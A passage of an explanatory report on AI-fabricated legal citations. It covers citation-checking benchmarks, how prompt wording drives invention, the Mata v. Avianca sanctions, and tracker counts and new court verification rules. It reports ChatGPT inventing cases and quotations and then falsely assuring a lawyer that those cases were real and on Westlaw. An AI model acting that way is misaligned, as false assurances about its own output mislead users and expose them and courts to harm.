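The wording of the prompts is probably the main reason for the difference. A typical one said, "Cite relevant cases to support the objection", without asking for a number, a date range or a case on an exact point, so the model could cite cases it had memorized well. Many of Naboulsi's questions concerned one obscure or nonexistent source, so the model had no such choice. Part of the difference must also come from the models, since Naboulsi's were smaller than those behind ChatGPT. The choice of prompts should have raised the rates, though, because each came from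 a filing in which an AI had already made errors.

### Checking citations before filing

If models keep inventing some cases, software might catch them before a lawyer files the document. Liu and colleagues built a test for such software from 1,000 excerpts of appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots. They planted errors in half the excerpts and added 300 AI-written summaries of what a court had decided, most of them wrong.

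They score each checker in three ways. Recall is the share of the errors that it finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5, as an agent, could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions, in up to 30 steps per excerpt. It found 84.4% of the errors (recall), but only 40.8% of its flags were correct (precision), for an F1 of 55.0%. Without those tools, it found 58.2% of the errors. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms.

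| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall: name and number from different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall: altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall: misstated content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall: wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

The perfect score on nonexistent cases somewhat overstates performance, because the researchers made those citations by inventing series of law reports, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". An invented series is easier to spot than a plausible fake citation in a real one.

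Page numbers are hard to get right partly because free databases often lack them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Page numbers are much less of a problem when the agent has the full document. When Al Kalbani and colleagues supplied PDFs of all 102 articles, Codex gave the right page for all 100 of its quotations and Claude Code for 98 of 101.

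About 59 of every 100 alarms GPT-5 raised were false. By a rough calculation from the benchmark's totals, it would raise nearly 40 false alarms in a brief with 100 sound citations, while Claude Code would raise about six. A lawyer might still prefer GPT-5 for a short document, where there would be few false alarms. In a brief with hundreds of citations, checking the alarms could take so long that people stop reading them.

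Many false alarms come from treating a missing record as proof of invention. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that CourtListener couldn't find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Some developers write this mistake into their instructions. In *CiteCheck* (2026), the instructions for the comparison models with web search included "Treat unverifiable citations as fabrications."

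Faulty checking also explains why *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported a rate of 17% for 50 survey papers about AI and later corrected it to about 0.14%.

Asking a chat model whether a reference is real works badly. Xu and colleagues asked their 13 models to judge 100 references, half of them valid, and the models were right only 38% of the time on average. Search was nominally on, but through the same setting as before, which may not have worked.

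Narrower tools can be very effective. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, with similar improvements for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano used the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 49 papers written by an AI system that checks its references. The audit found no invented references among the 1,814 cited, which suggests a true rate below about 0.2%.

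### What still depends on the prompt

No experiment here varied both search and the citation demand, so we don't know how much harm a strict demand does when a model can search. *HalluHard* always demanded citations, whereas Seo and colleagues didn't ask for any.

The instructions a model is given affect whether it searches. Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, and the number of prompts on which it searched fell from 634 to 478. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions written for o4-mini raised its number only from 140 to 169, so the model matters more than the instructions.

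The prompt also determines what counts as a complete answer when the search finds too little. Xu and colleagues demanded an exact number of references and forbade an empty list, and their models invented about half of the references. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked for as many articles as possible but required evidence for each. Unlike the first prompt, theirs allowed the model to stop when it ran out of real sources, and their tools invented none in the five scored searches. The models in the second study were also about a year newer and had better search tools, so the prompt alone can't explain the difference in results.

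For an assistant with search, the law firm could change its instruction to:

> Search before you answer. Name only a case whose text you have opened, and quote the sentence that supports your answer. If you find no such case, write "Case: none found."

Asking for a quotation demands more precision, but a model that has opened the case can copy the sentence instead of inventing it. The lawyer can then search the decision for those words. Codex and Claude Code copied every quotation from the supplied weather articles word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of 101 quotations. A genuine quotation can still come from the losing side's argument or from a decision that a higher court has overturned, so the lawyer needs to read the surrounding text and check that the case is still good law.

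## What court sanctions show about the prompts behind fake citations

Court records show that a plain request for case law can be enough to make a chatbot invent cases, but they don't show how often that happens or whether a different prompt would have prevented it. In the best-known case, a lawyer first told ChatGPT to argue a legal point, and it cited nothing. When he then asked for case law, it invented cases. By November 23, 2026, a public tracker listed 2,334 court matters involving AI hallucinations. Judges in these matters mainly ask whether the lawyer checked the citations, so court records often leave out the prompt.

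### From an argument to a list of cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused (or "tolled") the deadline. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

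Schwartz later filed his chat history with the court. Judge P. Kevin Castel quoted five of the prompts in his June 2023 sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*. The table lists shortened versions of those prompts and what each one added.

| Request | What it added |
|---|---|
| "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" | One side of an argument, without a request for sources |
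| "provide case law in support" | A citation demand |
| "show me specific holdings in federal cases" | Only federal courts, what each court decided, and an airline's bankruptcy |
| "show me more cases" | A larger number |
| "give me some cases" | Only cases under the Montreal Convention |

ChatGPT answered the first prompt with general remarks about the treaty, deadlines and bankruptcy. It noted that the answer depended on the country, then concluded that a bankruptcy did pause the deadline, but it cited no cases. According to the *Memorandum of Law* by Schwartz's lawyers, Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023), ChatGPT responded to the second prompt with three cases, including citations, summaries and long, favorable quotations. Castel includes that prompt among those that produced fake cases.

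The model therefore began inventing cases when Schwartz first demanded citations, before he asked for specific holdings or federal courts. His later prompts asked for more precise results, but the topic was already so narrow that there may not have been even one real case to find. Avianca's lawyers pointed out that Mata's side had cited no existing authority for pausing the two-year deadline.

This resembles Naboulsi's comparison of prompts with and without a citation demand, but it is much weaker evidence because the prompts came one after another in a single conversation with an early version of ChatGPT. By the time Schwartz asked for case law, ChatGPT had stated that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, so he was asking it to support its own claim. None of the prompts Castel quotes assigned a persona or allowed for the possibility that no such case existed.

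### "Is Varghese a real case"

One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. The text ChatGPT produced named three real judges. It first described a lawsuit over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then one by Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight from Bangkok, and it broke off without a conclusion. Its docket number and its place in the printed law reports belonged to other cases.

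The fake opinion also contained faulty references. Castel lists four cited cases that don't exist and two real cases cited with the wrong volume and page. Others are real cases that don't contain the quoted words or support the point. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

Avianca's lawyers told the court on March 15 that they couldn't find most of the cases. In April, Castel ordered copies. Schwartz found two of the eight on his firm's research service and went back to ChatGPT for the other six. Maulsby and colleagues say that each time he asked for specific case support, ChatGPT answered "Certainly!" and supplied what it called a brief excerpt. A request for a decision's text is about as precise as a citation demand can be, and in this case it produced only longer fabrications.

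Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". It replied that the cases were real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases. Neither question demanded a citation, and ChatGPT could have answered that the cases were fake. But the conversation already contained its own confident claims, and Pagadala and colleagues found that newer models often repeat a wrong answer they appear to have given earlier.

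It isn't clear when Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether its content was reliable. In his *Affidavit* (2023), he swore that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content, which suggested that it had misled him. Less than two weeks later, he declared that he had asked only after a court order in May made him suspicious. Judge Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

Schwartz, the colleague who signed the filing and their firm had to pay a $5,000 penalty jointly. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, and that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March. He sanctioned them for failing to check the cases and then continuing to defend them, which would have been just as wrong if Schwartz had written a better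 prompt.

### What later cases reveal about the prompt

Some later cases reveal much less. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to explain where two nonexistent opinions and at least five nonexistent quotations came from. According to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026), he said only that the material "did not come from a verified review" of the opinions. The judges suspected AI but could not rule out that the lawyer had made up the citations himself.

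In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, a law firm's in-house AI tool invented eight cases. In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025), Morgan, the drafter's supervisor, reports that the drafter mistakenly thought the tool was fully capable of researching and drafting briefs. The declaration doesn't quote what the drafter asked the tool to do or include any system prompt. An in-house tool's system prompt could contain an instruction such as "Always cite the exact case," which would be missing from even a complete copy of what the lawyer typed.

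Two other lawyers said they had used AI to revise a brief. If so, a model can add fake material without an explicit request for sources. In California, a lawyer named Mostafavi received a $10,000 fine over an appeal. According to Datamation's *California Judge Slaps Lawyer with $10,000 Fine for ChatGPT-Generated Brief*, he said he wrote the draft himself, then ran it through ChatGPT to improve the writing, and didn't know it might insert citations.

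The other case is *Leiske v. Kidd*, a business dispute in Delaware that Brinsa (2026) describes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. After their opponents found fabricated quotations in a brief, the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had used an AI tool to revise it and had not verified its citations. They then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Anyone who searched for the quoted words would have caught the first version, but a reader has to know what the cases decided to catch the second.

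Both accounts come from lawyers defending themselves, and asking a model to "improve the writing" is less damaging to admit than asking it to "find me some cases". Without the actual wording of the prompts, we can't tell whether either lawyer demanded citations.

### Courts also demand exact citations

Mostafavi's account is plausible because a legal brief calls for citations whatever the user types. The court in *Mata* required lawyers opposing a motion to set out "the cases and other authorities relied upon" in a memorandum. Courts can also require exact page numbers. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 Ohio federal case in which a lawyer gave no page numbers and the judge warned that the court would disregard citations to case law that lacked them.

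Even if the law firm deleted "Always cite the exact case" from its system prompt, it would still be demanding exact case citations whenever it asked for a draft to file.

For drafting, telling the model what to do when it has no case may help more. The firm could write, "Keep my citations as they are and add none. Where a case is missing, write [case needed]." Models followed Naser's ban on references when they explained a topic, but none of the experiments described so far tested whether they would follow such a ban while polishing a brief.

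### How many cases there are

The most widely used count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who began tracking court decisions about AI hallucinations in April 2025. In October 2026, Demir cited 2,203 cases from the tracker, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 cases, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. By November 23 the total had reached 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

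The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 when Robert's article appeared, and would end with about 200 at the same pace. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Some of the apparent decline is probably due to delays in recording decisions. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) gave the total as 719 in January, but the November figures imply that about 944 matters date from before 2026. Many older decisions must therefore have entered the tracker late, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

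Decisions also come long after the prompts that led to them. In autumn 2026, a Delaware federal court sanctioned two lawyers over a brief from 2025. A drop in decisions this year may partly reflect the models and habits of a year ago.

Misattribution may be harder to reduce than invention, even when a model can search. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

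Most people in the tracker represent themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. A separate British collection reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classes 64% as involving people or companies without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. Comparing the groups would require knowing how many filings each made with AI.

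### What the sanctions respond to

Penalties in late 2026 range from modest fines to losing the case. The Delaware court found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

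A lawyer in New York fared much worse. A federal judge first imposed case-terminating sanctions, which end a case because of one side's misconduct. By mid-October the judge had also ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* says he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly.

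The New Mexico Supreme Court held a lawyer in contempt over an appeal brief in a murder case, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), he admitted using ChatGPT to prepare the brief, which contained testimony from four invented witnesses and misrepresented two real decisions. He had not checked the brief or told his client about the false statements. A prompt about citations would not have covered the witnesses, so a rule such as "never invent a case" is too narrow for a whole brief.

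These penalties depend on what the lawyers checked, admitted and corrected, so a larger fine doesn't indicate a worse prompt. The New Mexico fine equals the one in *Mata*, although the New Mexico brief contained invented testimony and the *Mata* brief contained invented case law. In *Wadsworth*, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the court fined the drafter $3,000 and revoked the drafter's permission to appear in the case, and fined each of the other lawyers $1,000. By Morgan's account, two of the lawyers who signed the motion never saw it before it was filed.

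It's also unclear how well the penalties deter anyone. A federal judge in Alabama complained in July 2025 that reprimands and modest fines weren't enough, as Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* reports. The quarterly decline in 2026 could mean lawyers have since become more careful, but better models would also produce one.

### New rules about checking

Several states are responding with verification rules. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. California already requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinations. Under a Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Florida has already adopted a requirement, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling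 Hallucinations* (2026), that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited".

Citing *Pruitt v. Lakemont Rentals* would violate all three rules. The Texas proposal is the most explicit about false statements about real cases, because it names quotations and holdings as well as citations. It should cover a lawyer who cites *Brown v. Board of Education* and makes up a holding about repainting.

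All of these rules apply to what a lawyer files, so they don't cover the prompt. That makes sense for a court, which needs accurate filings however the lawyer produced them. But the rules may make the prompts behind the remaining errors even harder to study. If more lawyers check their citations, fewer invented ones will reach a judge, even if models invent them just as often as before.

### Why counting cases can't settle the question

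The tracker counts court decisions, so it misses every invented case that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before filing. It also misses every conversation in which the model said it knew of no case, and a comparison of prompts would need those conversations.

Not every fake citation comes from AI. Liu and colleagues point to a made-up citation that a court discussed in 2009, long before chatbots. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a brief that cited two fictitious cases. Its author denied using generative AI to write that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments based on them and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, without determining where the cases had come from. A commercial incident tracker still listed the case as an AI failure, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026). Charlotin discloses that his tracker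 also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged.

The total is tiny compared with all litigation, as Social Science Space points out, and Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". To calculate a fabrication rate, we would have to divide the total by the number of filings people prepared with AI, rather than the number of lawsuits, and nobody knows how many such filings there are.

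Even a complete set of prompts from sanctioned lawyers wouldn't show whether citation demands are to blame. Suppose that a share *s* of those prompts contained a citation demand, compared with a share *a* of all prompts that people use for legal filings. The risk of a sanction with a demand, divided by the risk without one, is

*s*(1 − *a*) / [*a*(1 − *s*)]

If 95% of the sanctioned lawyers had demanded citations, we would still need to know what share of all legal prompts contain such a demand to tell whether those prompts are riskier. If the share is 80%, a prompt with a demand is 4.75 times as risky as one without. If it is 95%, the risk is the same, and if it is 98%, a prompt with a demand is less than half as risky. The share is probably high, because legal research is largely a search for authorities, but no one has measured it.

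The ratio could mislead even if someone measured it. People may demand exact cases mostly when the question is hard or they are short of time, and several lawyers have told courts that they lacked the time to check. Hard questions and time pressure would both raise the number of sanctions even if the demand had no effect. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their ChatGPT drafting experiment by giving every model the same prompts, but they did not compare prompts with and without a demand.

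Courts could make their records more useful by asking for the full chat history, including any system prompt, whenever a lawyer admits that AI invented a citation. Researchers could then rerun the conversation many times, with and without the request for case law. In *Mata*, they would start every run from Schwartz's first prompt and omit the request for cases from half of them.
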